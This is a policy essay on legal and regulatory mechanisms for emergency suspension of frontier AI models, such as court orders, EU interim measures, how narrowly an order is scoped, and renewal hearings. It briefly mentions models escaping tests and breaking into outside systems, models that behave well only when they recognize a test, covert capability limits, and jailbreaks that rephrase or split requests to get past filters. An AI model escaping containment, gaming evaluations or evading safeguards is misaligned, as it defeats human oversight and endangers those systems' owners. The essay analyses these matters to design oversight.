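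In December 2025, the DEA suspended the registration of a Florida pharmacy called SmartCareRx. The agency had finished investigating more than four months earlier and never explained how an imminent danger could wait that long. It accused the pharmacy of a drug deal in a parking lot on March 14, but by the agency's own account the pharmacy didn't buy those drugs until March 18. Three months after the suspension, the agency had neither held nor scheduled a hearing. In *Adya LLC v. U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2026), a judge on the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the suspension except for the three drugs at the center of the case.

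Neither judge needed expertise in pharmacy to notice these problems. A judge in June could likewise have asked why a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards justified an order covering Mythos 5. The pharmacies won both cases, so these cases don't show how often the DEA is wrong. Courts also disagree about how closely to review the agency's decisions. The West Virginia judge took the DEA's factual findings as a starting point but decided independently whether they amounted to an imminent danger. Other judges have asked only whether the agency's conclusion was arbitrary.

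The FAA's system has the best timetable. The agency can take away a pilot's or an airline's certificate immediately, but the holder then has 48 hours to ask the NTSB to review whether there is an emergency. The NTSB must answer within five days. If it disagrees with the FAA, the holder can keep flying during the appeal. An AI statute should copy this early ruling on urgency, but perhaps not the NTSB judge's general practice of assuming at that stage that the FAA's allegations are true, because a factual mistake can then go uncorrected until the full appeal.

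The NTSB is also less independent than a court, as President Trump showed in 2025 when he removed one of its members, Alvin Brown. It reviews orders against certificates, but suspending a model is most like grounding a whole type of aircraft, which airlines have to challenge in a federal appeals court.

An agency can also act too slowly. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, regulators in China and Europe grounded the aircraft while the FAA still said it had no basis to do so. The FAA grounded it a day after the Europeans did. An agency that works closely with a company may be reluctant to restrict the company's product, so others need a way to raise the alarm.

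The closest federal equivalent to a red-flag order is a temporary restraining order issued without notice under Rule 65(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The party asking for the order must present specific sworn facts, and its lawyer must certify any efforts to notify the other side and explain why notice shouldn't be required. The respondent can ask the judge to dissolve the order after giving that party two days' notice. Private parties normally have to post security to cover the respondent's losses if the order turns out to be wrongful, but the federal government doesn't.

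Federal judges use this rule routinely, so an AI statute could borrow it almost unchanged. But the rule provides only a procedure, and Congress hasn't passed a law that allows a court to take a dangerous model offline.

### How Europe does it

European regulators more often act first and defend the decision in court later. Under Article 66 of the EU's data-protection law, a national regulator that sees an urgent need to protect people's rights can impose measures in its own country for up to three months. To get permanent measures, it can ask the European Data Protection Board, a body of the national regulators, for a decision within two weeks. Norway used this route in 2023 to stop Meta from using personal data for targeted advertising. Before the three months ran out, the board decided that a lasting ban should apply across the European Economic Area.

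The best-known European order against an AI product is the one Italy's data-protection authority issued over ChatGPT on March 30, 2023. It told OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, without hearing from the company first. The authority objected, among other things, that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on people's data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI then had no office in the EU, so the regulator could use its ordinary powers and the three-month limit did not apply. The order covered only personal data, but OpenAI responded by blocking the whole service in Italy. OpenAI restored the service on April 28, after giving users more information and a way to object to the use of their data. As with Fable 5, the quickest way to restore service was to satisfy the official who had issued the order.

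In August 2024, Ireland's data-protection regulator asked the High Court for an urgent order to stop the social network X from training its chatbot, Grok, on Europeans' posts. X agreed within days to suspend the practice, so the court never ruled on the merits. One settlement is weak evidence, but going through an ordinary court did not obviously slow the regulator down.

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, much broader powers over general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model and ask its developer to take specific measures. *Article 93* of the Act allows it to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

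The Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and if the developer promises to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to the way companies settle EU competition cases. Such a settlement resembles the bargain that ended the Fable suspension, except that a formal decision would record which promises the developer had to keep.

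The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) provides for something closer to an emergency order. It lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding (one based on a first look at the evidence) that the developer has broken the AI Act, and the case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects. The regulation took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

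The developer has few protections at this stage. The regulation sets no expiry date or hearing for an interim measure. A developer gets at least twenty-one days to answer preliminary findings, but those come later, in a case that could lead to a fine, and it can't see the Commission's file until then. It could ask the EU's courts in Luxembourg to suspend the measure. The AI Act itself uses the word "requesting" for a withdrawal, so the developer could argue that the Commission has used procedural rules to give itself a power to order one.

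The interim power also differs from a red-flag law because it requires an infringement, so it wouldn't cover a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule.

By early December 2026, the Commission had not publicly used this power against OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models had escaped from tests and broken into other organizations' systems that summer. It was preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information". Legal experts doubt that the AI Act covers incidents during internal tests, because the Act exempts research.

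The Commission has used or threatened interim measures against AI companies under other laws:

- In January it began investigating whether X had dealt properly with the risks of adding Grok to its platform, including sexually explicit fake images, as the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains. It said it might impose interim measures if X made no "meaningful adjustments", according to the Law Society Gazette's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026).
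- In June it ordered Meta to let rival AI assistants back onto WhatsApp within five working days. The order protects competition and restores access, so it is the reverse of a suspension.
- In August it brought ChatGPT under the same platform law that covers X, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). That law also allows interim measures, but only for a specified, renewable period.

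The Meta case shows how slow an "interim" order can be when the company gets a proper chance to respond. The European Commission opened its investigation in December 2025, sent Meta formal objections in February and April, and issued the order on June 9 (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). It was only the second such order under competition rules dating from 2003. The order can last up to three years while the investigation continues (MLex, *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). Meta said it would appeal (Stan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp AI rival access in 5 days*, 2026). Six months of preparation may be reasonable in a competition case, but it would be too slow to stop an attack that someone could carry out with a model tonight.

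### Combining an agency with a court

In the simplest arrangement, which follows the red-flag model, an agency petitions and a federal judge decides. Its main weakness is that it is too slow for the rare emergency in which even a few hours matter. Under surveillance law, the attorney general can authorize an emergency wiretap alone, but must inform a judge at the time and apply for approval within seven days. An AI statute could similarly let the agency suspend a model for 48 hours on its own authority if it filed its petition at the same time. The agency should seldom need this power, because judges can be reached by telephone.

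Training ten or so ordinary federal judges to hear AI suspension cases would be more sensible than creating a specialist court. A specialist court could have the necessary expertise, as Germany's Federal Patent Court does by having judges with scientific training sit alongside lawyers. But it might hear only one or two cases a year, too few to keep its judges in practice. Cases would be assigned among the trained federal judges by lot, so that the government couldn't choose a sympathetic one.

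Each judge would also need a technical adviser whom neither side had hired. Federal judges can already appoint their own experts, and since 2015 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has been able to call on outsiders to challenge the government's arguments or explain technology.

Neutral advisers would be hard to find because many people who can test a frontier model work for a developer or sell services to one. The European Commission must consider an expert's contracts with AI companies over at least the previous twelve months, and developers can object to the experts it appoints. A US court could require similar disclosures and let both sides object, without automatically rejecting everyone who has worked for a lab.

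The Atlantic Council essay proposes splitting the decision between two parts of the Commerce Department, with no court involved at the start. The department's export-control bureau could restrict a model only after CAISI, the department's AI testing center, had made a written finding. Congress would see the finding within 48 hours. Such a finding would have improved the evidence in June.

It would do less for independence, because CAISI and the export-control bureau both report to the commerce secretary. A secretary who wanted a model offline would oversee the people deciding whether the facts justified that. CAISI is also underfunded and had no confirmed director when the essay appeared. Europe has similar staffing trouble. Christoph cites a report recommending at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

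Another problem is that CAISI's testing is voluntary for developers, and the president probably can't make it mandatory, according to *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026). CAISI can test a public chatbot like any other customer, but it can't inspect the weights or the monitoring system without the developer's help. If a restriction required a CAISI finding, a developer could make that finding harder to reach by refusing to cooperate, so Congress would have to let a judge order access.

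Under the best arrangement, a judge would decide whether to issue the order, using CAISI's finding as evidence. The people who ran the tests would sign the finding and attach any disagreement among them, and the agency would file it with its petition. The judge would rule on urgency within a day or two and on the danger itself at the hearing. This would be a little slower than letting the agency issue the order, but it would still use all of the government's expertise.

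### Who may start a case

If only one federal agency could petition, nobody could act when it was wrong to do nothing, as the FAA was in 2019. But if anyone could petition, developers would spend much of their time in court. Connecticut's compromise for relatives of gun owners offers a way out, and an AI version might work like this:

| Who | What they could do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | Petition the court | Political pressure |
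| State attorney general | Petition if the agency doesn't act within three days | Many overlapping cases |
| Outside evaluator or auditor | Trigger an investigation | Dependence on the developer |
| Employee | Trigger an investigation in confidence | Retaliation, or a personal grudge |
| Rival, investor or customer | Trigger an investigation after disclosing its interests | Profit from the outcome |

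State attorneys general are the best backup because they have lawyers and subpoena powers, and the president can't fire them. Many also want to run for higher office, and a case against a famous AI company would bring them a lot of publicity. Children's online privacy law handles this well by letting a state attorney general sue in federal court but requiring notice to the Federal Trade Commission, which can then join the case. For AI, all state petitions should go to the same group of trained federal judges, so that a developer doesn't face different orders in different states.

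Outside evaluators know the most about how a model behaves under pressure, but they often need the developer's permission to test it. An evaluator who asked for a suspension might never get access again. The AI Act has a useful halfway step. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a systemic risk, which can lead to an official evaluation without the panel having to decide whether to restrict the model.

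Employees may know about failed tests or ignored warnings that no outsider could discover. The statute should let them report in confidence despite any nondisclosure agreement, and should forbid the company from punishing them for it. They should have to swear to what they saw. An anonymous tip could still justify testing the model, but a judge shouldn't suspend a model that millions of people use because of an unsigned statement.

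Rival developers are the hardest group to decide on. They would profit from a suspension, but they also have some of the few teams that can find serious flaws, so ignoring them would be foolish.

Amazon, the source of the June report, invested in Anthropic, sold the company's models to cloud customers, and developed models of its own. It therefore had an investor's reason to keep a flaw quiet and a competitor's reason to exaggerate it. Nobody can tell from such motives alone whether a report is true, so the agency should repeat the test itself before it petitions.

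### Preventing abuse

False statements under oath are already a crime, but the more likely abuse is a true statement that someone uses selectively. Nearly every model has some jailbreak. An official who disliked a company, or a rival that wanted its customers, would only have to look for one. A statute could make this harder with a few rules:

- Anyone who reports a danger discloses shares, contracts, competing products and any bet on the developer's share price.
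- Reports go in writing to the agency's technical staff, who share the details with the developer within a day unless a judge allows a delay. A telephone call between a chief executive and a cabinet member doesn't count.
- The agency runs the same test on the leading competing models and gives the judge the results. If several fail, it has to explain why it wants an order against only one.
- The agency keeps a record of every contact with the White House, other departments and outside companies about the case. The judge can read it, and the developer can too unless it contains secrets.
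- If the government misled the court, it pays the developer's legal costs.

The comparison with other models would be the most useful of these because it would catch political retaliation and commercial manipulation without requiring anyone to prove a motive, which the courts in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon found hard to agree on. Testing five models takes longer than testing one, so for an interim order the agency could submit quick results and finish the testing before the hearing.

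These rules wouldn't stop a determined administration that controlled the agency and could point to a real flaw. But they would create a record, and a judge who saw that four similar models had failed the same test would have a good reason to refuse the order.

### Should customers have a say?

Customers probably have no constitutional right to a hearing of their own, but Congress could give them a role. The SEC already accepts petitions from anyone a suspension harms, so a person with thirteen shares could have a claim. The West Virginia pharmacy case shows what users can add. The judge began with the state's shortage of addiction treatment, noting that some pharmacies refused to serve people seeking it. The DEA had treated these patients' long journeys as suspicious, but many traveled because they couldn't get treatment closer to home.

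A developer wants its model back too, but it will accept terms that protect most of its revenue even if they leave some users out. This weakens the usual objection that the developer will speak for its customers. In June, Anthropic did so only partly. It negotiated while its customer Legion LegalTech went to court, and the eventual deal did nothing for foreign customers who wanted Mythos 5.

Millions of users can't take part in an urgent hearing, and most would make the same complaint. The court could appoint one lawyer to represent them, and hospitals, network defenders and others with urgent needs could send that lawyer short written statements within the first two days. The lawyer would argue about the harm the suspension causes and who could safely keep access, and would leave the agency and the developer to argue about how dangerous the model is.

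## What exactly should the order switch off?

Police who carry out a red-flag order take a person's guns and can later return them. A frontier model is at once a service people use over the internet, a file of weights on the developer's servers, and a component in other companies' products. A court can therefore order a partial shutdown, but any partial shutdown leaves some way around it.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists measures developers can take when they discover that a model already in use is dangerous. These range from blocking particular users to shutting the model down completely, with limits in between on how much people can use the model, what it can do and what they can use it for. A court would mostly be choosing from these same measures.

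### One account

The narrowest order locks one person's account. A California judge issued one in April 2026 in *Doe v. OpenAI*, at the request of a woman who said a ChatGPT user was stalking her.

According to Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), the user was Doe's former boyfriend, and ChatGPT encouraged his beliefs that he had cured sleep apnea and that she was manipulating him. He allegedly used ChatGPT to encode a death threat and to write dozens of false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues.

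OpenAI had deactivated his account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and upheld the decision on appeal, but reversed it the next day and apologized to him. Doe reported him by name in November. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but took no action that she could see. Police arrested the man in January on felony charges that included bomb threats. A court found him incompetent and committed him to a mental health facility, then ordered his release on April 8 because the state had taken too long to transfer him there from jail.

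Doe sued the next day. On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on May 6 and to give Doe's lawyers the man's chat logs by April 17, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI says it had already suspended the account on April 8, so the order mainly prevented the company from changing its mind again. A local newspaper quoted one of Doe's lawyers as saying the man had threatened Doe since his release, according to Harrison Dupré's *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her*. No news outlet appears to have reported the outcome of the May 6 hearing.

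The law professor Eugene Volokh criticized the order in *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The man whose ChatGPT access the order cut off was not a party to the case, and the judge didn't hear from him. OpenAI raised his free-speech rights on his behalf, citing *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept sex offenders off social media. The company argued that barring someone from ChatGPT for every purpose, including looking up information, would be far too broad.

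Volokh agrees that the procedure raises serious First Amendment concerns and asks whether a court could also make Google close someone's Gmail account. OpenAI can drop a customer, but a court order to do so restricts the customer's speech. He accepts that an emergency order might still be justified, especially if a court has found that the person committed a crime and is seriously ill.

California's test for these orders made the problem worse. The judge weighs the plaintiff's likely harm against the defendant's. The defendant was OpenAI, which loses almost nothing by closing one account, and the man's loss did not count. He also couldn't correct mistakes in the evidence. Doe's lawyers cited a chat titled "Fetal suffocation calculation" as a sign of violent planning, but Volokh guesses that it concerned the man's theories about sleep apnea in pregnancy.

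In a case like this, an AI statute should make the user the respondent and give him his own notice and hearing. If he is too ill to take part, a lawyer should speak for him. The developer would only carry out the order.

Locking an account stops someone who depends on one service and isn't trying hard to get around the lock. It fails if they open another account under a false name, switch to a rival chatbot, or use another company's app built on the same model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that developers can identify paying customers more easily than people who reach the model through someone else's app.

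### A class of users

A developer can block everyone in a certain country, everyone below a certain age, or everyone except approved customers. An order to do this makes sense if the danger comes from a recognizable group, and it works only if the developer can tell who belongs to that group.

Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in June 2026, so an order against foreign nationals cut off everyone. A law-firm guide, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need internal controls for checking nationality. With those controls, a similar order might cut off fewer people. The order would still be a poor way to stop foreign spies, who can hack an American's account or pay an American to use the model for them.

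A list of approved customers is easier to enforce because the developer checks a few organizations instead of sorting millions of people. But it can fail if attackers break into an approved customer's account. O'Brien and colleagues describe an imaginary company that decides against keeping its approved customers online during an attack because of that risk.

A judge can prevent an accidental shutdown by asking the developer, before signing or within hours afterwards, whether it can carry out the order as written. If it can't, the judge should decide whether to widen the order or try a different restriction. In June, that choice was left to Anthropic, which had to comply immediately.

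### One capability

A developer usually blocks a capability by putting a filter between the model and its users. The filter checks for dangerous requests or answers, such as malware or the genetic sequence of a virus. Retraining is slower and may not remove the ability. O'Brien and colleagues note that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous answers without deleting the underlying knowledge.

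This kind of order doesn't disrupt most people's work, but an attacker can get around the filter by rephrasing a request or splitting a harmful task into pieces that look harmless. A stricter filter catches more of these attempts but also blocks more legitimate work. The problem is worst in computer security, where finding a flaw to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit it.

Users should also know when a limit applies to them. Two days before the June shutdown, Anthropic walked back covert limits on Fable 5's capabilities after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage" (Goldman 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). A hidden limit could lead a scientist to trust a bad answer to a question the model could have got right. The filter that Anthropic added later that month tells users when it blocks a request, and a court order should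 require the same notice.

### The model's own tools, and its speed

To limit what a model does unattended, the developer can take away its tools and stop it from setting itself new tasks, so that it only answers questions.

This works well in the developer's own apps. It works less well for business customers, who can write software that reads the model's answers and carries out any commands in them, even though the developer sends only text. The developer can forbid this in its contracts and cut off customers it catches, but it won't catch all of them.

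A related measure limits the number of requests each user can make per hour. O'Brien and colleagues describe a fictional company that raises this limit, allowing automated agents to run for long stretches for the first time. Someone then uses them to destabilize a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except emergency services, energy firms and similar customers. A limit like this can slow a mass phishing campaign, but it doesn't stop the model from explaining how to make a pathogen in a single answer.

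### An earlier version

Sometimes the developer can withdraw the newest version and move its users to an older one, which is often the least disruptive way to deal with a dangerous new ability. This is partly what happened in June, when Anthropic's other models stayed online (Fortune, 2026).

Moving users to an older version of the model fails if that version has the same problem. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8 found the same software vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find, so moving users to it would not have kept that ability from attackers. Before ordering the switch, the court should see how both versions perform on the same test. Products that customers have tuned to one model may also work badly with another, and the developer may already have retired the older version. A statute could require developers to keep the previous version ready for use.

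### All outside access, and then internal use

To cut off all outside access, a developer has to stop its own service and get cloud companies to stop offering the model. Anthropic sells Fable through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so an order that named only Anthropic's website would leave the model available through three large cloud companies. A complete cutoff stops all new misuse of the service, but it can't take back answers people already have.

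O'Brien and colleagues also list cutting the power to the machines that run the model and destroying its data. Neither belongs in an interim order. Deleting the model would make a mistaken order impossible to reverse and would destroy evidence that both sides need for the hearing.

Restricting the developer's internal use goes further still and is justified only if the danger exists inside the company. Employees might be about to leak the model, or it might have broken out of a test, as OpenAI's models did in the Hugging Face incident. The developer would close its staff's accounts and stop experiments. A small team would keep an isolated copy to test and repair the model, because the order is meant to bring about that repair.

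An order to stop internal experiments is the hardest to check, because nobody outside the company would notice whether they had stopped, as customers do when a public service goes down. Inspectors would need to visit, or at least see the activity records and computing bills.

### Copies, descendants and rivals

All of these measures work only if the developer controls the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that a developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, and that users can get past the safeguards by fine-tuning the model (training it further on new examples). According to NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, the developer also can't see what those users are doing. O'Brien and colleagues leave open models out of their framework because most of its restrictions would be unenforceable on them.

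An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that this is too pessimistic. To use an open model, people have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on a cloud service such as Amazon's, and a US ban can cover both. The essay compares a banned model to other goods on the dark web, which most companies and ordinary users avoid. It concedes that US law can't easily reach companies and data centers abroad.

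An order against a published model should therefore name the large platforms and cloud companies as well as the developer. It would deter casual users and many criminals, but would do little to stop a foreign intelligence service or anyone who had already downloaded a copy. A broad ban would also be unpopular with businesses. Nearly 200 US startups have urged the government not to ban Chinese open-weight models, warning of higher costs and less competition, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

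This gap will matter more as open models improve. In July 2026 Lawfare predicted that open-weight models would soon be capable of the sort of hacking seen in the Hugging Face incident. When that happens, suspending a closed model with the same ability will protect very few people.

Derived models make it harder to decide what the order should name. A developer may sell one model as several products, as Anthropic does with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Customers may also have fine-tuned versions on the developer's servers, and other companies may have trained their own models on its answers. An order that names one product would leave all of these available, but an order that covers everything derived from the model would also suspend many harmless models.

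A sensible compromise is for the order to cover every version that runs on the restricted weights, unless the developer shows that a version lacks the dangerous ability or has safeguards that contain it. On the first day, the developer should give the court a list of all versions that run on those weights. A model that another company trained on the restricted model's answers belongs to that company, so it needs its own petition and hearing.

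Attackers can also switch to an equally capable model, so restricting one model may achieve little unless the government also restricts the others that failed the same test.

### What a sudden cutoff costs users

The suspension of Fable 5 is the best evidence so far of this harm, though it probably understates it. Anthropic said it was recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but the model was only three days old. O'Brien and colleagues had noted that two earlier models were also withdrawn before many other products depended on them. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after sixteen hours, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days. They warned that withdrawing an established model could break customers' applications and, in some industries, cause deaths.

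Even so, the June cutoff caught some businesses unprepared, including Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued. In *Fable 5 Shutdown Exposes Every Agency's AI Blind Spot*, Cripps called the cutoff a stress test for teams that rely on a single provider.

Other companies had a substitute ready. According to Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, the company's AI agents, which maintain websites, switched automatically to Opus 4.8 and stayed there after Fable returned unless customers switched them back. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, told businesses not to expect a simple return to normal because the safeguards and terms of access had changed. None of these accounts measures the losses the cutoff caused, and Cosmic was advertising its own product.

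Three kinds of preparation would reduce the harm:

- **Fallback models.** The law firm Baker McKenzie advises companies to plan for a model becoming unavailable and to consider using several, though it admits this can be costly and inefficient. A fallback from the same developer is convenient, but it may go offline too if the order covers related models.
- **Exemptions for critical services.** Hospitals, emergency services and electricity companies could apply before any emergency for permission to keep using a restricted model. They would need secure logins and close monitoring, since an exempt account would be valuable to an attacker. The court should be able to cancel the exemptions if the danger is the model's own behavior, because a hospital's copy might misbehave as well.
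- **Shutdown drills.** Once or twice a year, a developer could switch off a model for an hour for customers who had agreed to take part. It would learn how long its cloud partners take to respond and which customers' fallbacks fail. A drill could also include a narrow order, such as one against users in a single country, which would have revealed Anthropic's trouble with nationality before June.

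Fallback software that lets a business switch models in a second also lets an attacker do so, which is another reason to test rival models before suspending anything.

### From "deployment corrections" to the Kill Switch bill

O'Brien and colleagues wrote their menu for companies to use voluntarily. They borrowed the process from cybersecurity, where teams plan for incidents, watch for them, respond and then restore service. They recommended that developers write the possible restrictions into customers' contracts, so that customers wouldn't be surprised by them. They also worried that a company would lose business to less careful rivals if it pulled its model, and suggested regulation or financial incentives to offset this.

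A 2024 report by the same institute, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, described the measures as a spectrum of options that developers could combine. It added that the measures need preset thresholds and continuous monitoring to detect misuse.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which came before the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, has a section on a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". It lists slowing a model down, disabling a capability, suspending the model, shutting it down, and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. These measures should match how severe and immediate the risk is.

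The bill gives this framework little force. The homeland security secretary only has to consider requiring it, and to consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, when writing rules for companies. The emergency power is in a different subsection and allows any "proportionate" action. The examples it cites are stopping the model, ending users' access, suspending particular accounts or patterns of use, and shutting the model down. They don't include slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving users to a backup. The secretary could probably order these anyway, because the list isn't exclusive, but an official in a hurry is likely to choose from the examples.

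The bill's account provision also needs work. It covers any account that the secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or even the company's terms of service. The bill gives the affected user no hearing, so it would repeat the main fault of the *Doe* order, except that a cabinet secretary would decide instead of a judge.

Congress could fix the larger problem by moving the graduated list into the emergency power and requiring the order to include an explanation of why each milder measure would fail. The duty to consider critical infrastructure should also apply to the order.

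### Choosing the narrowest order that works

The judge should choose the narrowest restriction that blocks the route to harm shown in the evidence. The developer must be able to put it in place before the harm is likely, and attackers must not be able to get around it easily. The petitioner should have to explain why anything narrower would fail. Because only the developer knows what it can carry out and how quickly, it should have to tell the judge.

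| Source of the danger | Where to start | When to go further |
|---|---|---|
| One known person | Lock the account | The person keeps coming back under other names |
| A group the developer can identify | Block the group, or allow only approved customers | Members get in through other people's accounts |
| One harmful skill that any user could exploit | Filter that skill | Attackers keep getting past the filter |
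| The model acting unattended | Remove its own tool permissions | Customers reconnect it to tools of their own |
| A new version's behavior | Return to the earlier version | The earlier version behaves the same way |
| Theft or loss of control inside the company | Restrict internal use to a repair team | The public service runs the same model and poses the same danger |

A full suspension is necessary when any user might cause the harm, the developer can't separate the dangerous ability from ordinary use in time, and attackers couldn't easily get the same ability elsewhere. It may also be right for a few days while engineers build a filter. In that case, the order should include the test the filter must pass and switch to the narrower restriction once the filter passes.

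On June 12 this rule would probably have led to an order restricting one skill. The reported jailbreak relied on requests to repair code, so the judge could have told Anthropic to send those requests to Opus 4.8 until the company had a better filter. Many programmers would have been annoyed, but everyone else could have kept using Fable. Mythos 5 would have stayed online unless the government brought separate evidence against it. Once tests showed that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws, even that restriction would have been hard to justify.

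## How long should the order last, and what should the renewal hearing decide?

A red-flag order ends on a set date because the person's crisis has often passed by then, but nothing similar happens to a model. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), written six days into the June suspension, noted that Fable 5's benchmark scores "do not expire while the model sits suspended". Time alone is therefore no reason to restore access. An end date is still useful because it requires the government to return to court and show that the grounds for the order still hold.

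### What can change in a month

The developer may repair the safeguards, which is usually the quickest change and the only one it controls.

The owners of vulnerable systems may patch them. Patching removes the danger if the petition was about particular flaws, such as a hole in one company's hospital software. It helps much less if the model can find new flaws as fast as people fix the old ones.

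If rival developers release models with the same ability, the world becomes more dangerous, but suspending only one of those models no longer helps much. The order should then end, or the government should seek orders against the others too.

The first evidence may also turn out to be wrong, which would mean the danger never existed. A test that seemed to show a successful attack may have contained a mistake, or a weaker model may do the same thing.

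### Who has to prove what

The judge has four questions to decide at the renewal hearing, one for each of these possibilities. The government should have the burden of proof on each, since it is asking to keep a lawful product restricted.

| Question | Standard of proof | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model do the harmful task? | Clear and convincing | Repeated tests on the preserved model |
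| Can outsiders still get past the safeguards? | Clear and convincing | Tests of the safeguards as they are now |
| Does the model still add substantially to what attackers can do? | Preponderance | The same tests on the best rival models |
| Are the threatened systems still exposed? | Preponderance | Patching records from their owners |

The last question applies only if the petition relied on particular flaws. The government must win on every question that applies, because if it loses on any of them, the order no longer prevents the harm.

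The developer should have to explain its repair and hand it over for testing, and if it refuses, the judge should assume that the safeguards still fail. But once the government's engineers can test the repair themselves, the government should have to show the judge where it breaks, even though the developer built it. If the engineers have tried for two weeks and can't break it, the model should go back online.

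In nearly every state that Giffords compared, a petitioner has to meet the same standard to renew a red-flag order as to get the original long order. Maryland is more lenient and allows a six-month extension for "good cause". A judge could stretch those words to cover almost anything, so an AI statute shouldn't use them.

### What counts as a cure

Anthropic's new classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, a hundred attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the answers that may still get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. If so, the repair is much better than these percentages suggest, so a judge would want to read those answers.

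The repair was also narrow. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes it as a single filter tuned to block one technique. If the developer only had to block the exact prompt in the petition, an attacker could get around the fix by changing a few words. But if the developer had to block every possible jailbreak, no order would ever end. Anthropic says, and most researchers would agree, that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

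A sensible test lies between these two. The repair should stop the reported technique and close variants written by people who didn't build the repair. Any attack that still gets through shouldn't give the attacker the ability that justified the order. The developer should also be able to notice and lock out a user who keeps trying.

Testing this needn't take long. If testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds, they can be 95 percent confident that the success rate for attempts of that kind is below 1 percent. A computer can run 300 attempts in an afternoon, so testers spend most of their time writing good variants and reading the answers.

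Only changes that reduce the danger described in the petition should count as a cure. Anthropic's promises in June about future models wouldn't have counted, and a judge shouldn't keep a model offline to obtain similar promises.

### When the danger is the capability itself

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but a new filter would affect them differently. The complaint about Fable 5 was that its safeguards had failed, and a new filter could fix that. Mythos 5's customers need its hacking skills for defensive work, so a filter that blocked those skills would make the product useless to them.

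The usual remedy for a dangerous capability is to control who can use it, which is roughly what happened. Fable came back for everyone, while Mythos 5 came back only for approved US organizations. If the government can show that the approved customers are insecure, the remedy is a better list of customers. Otherwise, the order should end for those customers, even though the model is still as capable as it was.

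Rivals could take much longer to catch up than any interim order would last. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, which suggests a wait of months rather than weeks. Patching could also take months, though defenders with access to the model may find the flaws sooner.

A model that misbehaves on its own is a harder case. The developer can retrain it, but the retrained model may behave well only because it recognizes the test. The judge might then let the model answer questions but keep its tools switched off until it has a longer record of good behavior.

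A temporary order is the wrong tool for a capability that will remain dangerous for years. It can allow time to warn software companies and set up a list of approved customers. But an order that the government renews every month for three years is effectively a ban, and Congress should decide whether to impose one.

### Should the order end automatically?

If the order expires automatically, the side that wants the restriction has to seek renewal. Otherwise, the government can keep a model offline by doing nothing and use the delay to bargain for unrelated promises, as it could in June.

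The best argument against automatic expiry is that a dangerous model could return because someone missed a renewal deadline. Presidents have kept a national emergency over Iran going since 1995, but it technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the White House issued the renewal notice late, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. Officials could also miss the deadline for an AI model, and a two-month lapse could matter far more if that model helps people attack power grids.

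Mistakes should be easy to correct. The court should schedule the hearing when it issues the order, so that no one has to request it. If the judge needs more time, or the developer has caused a delay, the judge could extend the order once by up to seven days. If the agency isn't ready, the order should end. The agency could apply again the next morning, but it would have to notify the developer and meet the higher standard of proof that applies at a hearing. A missed date would then interrupt the suspension for a day or two, unless the agency's evidence is weak, in which case the suspension should end anyway.

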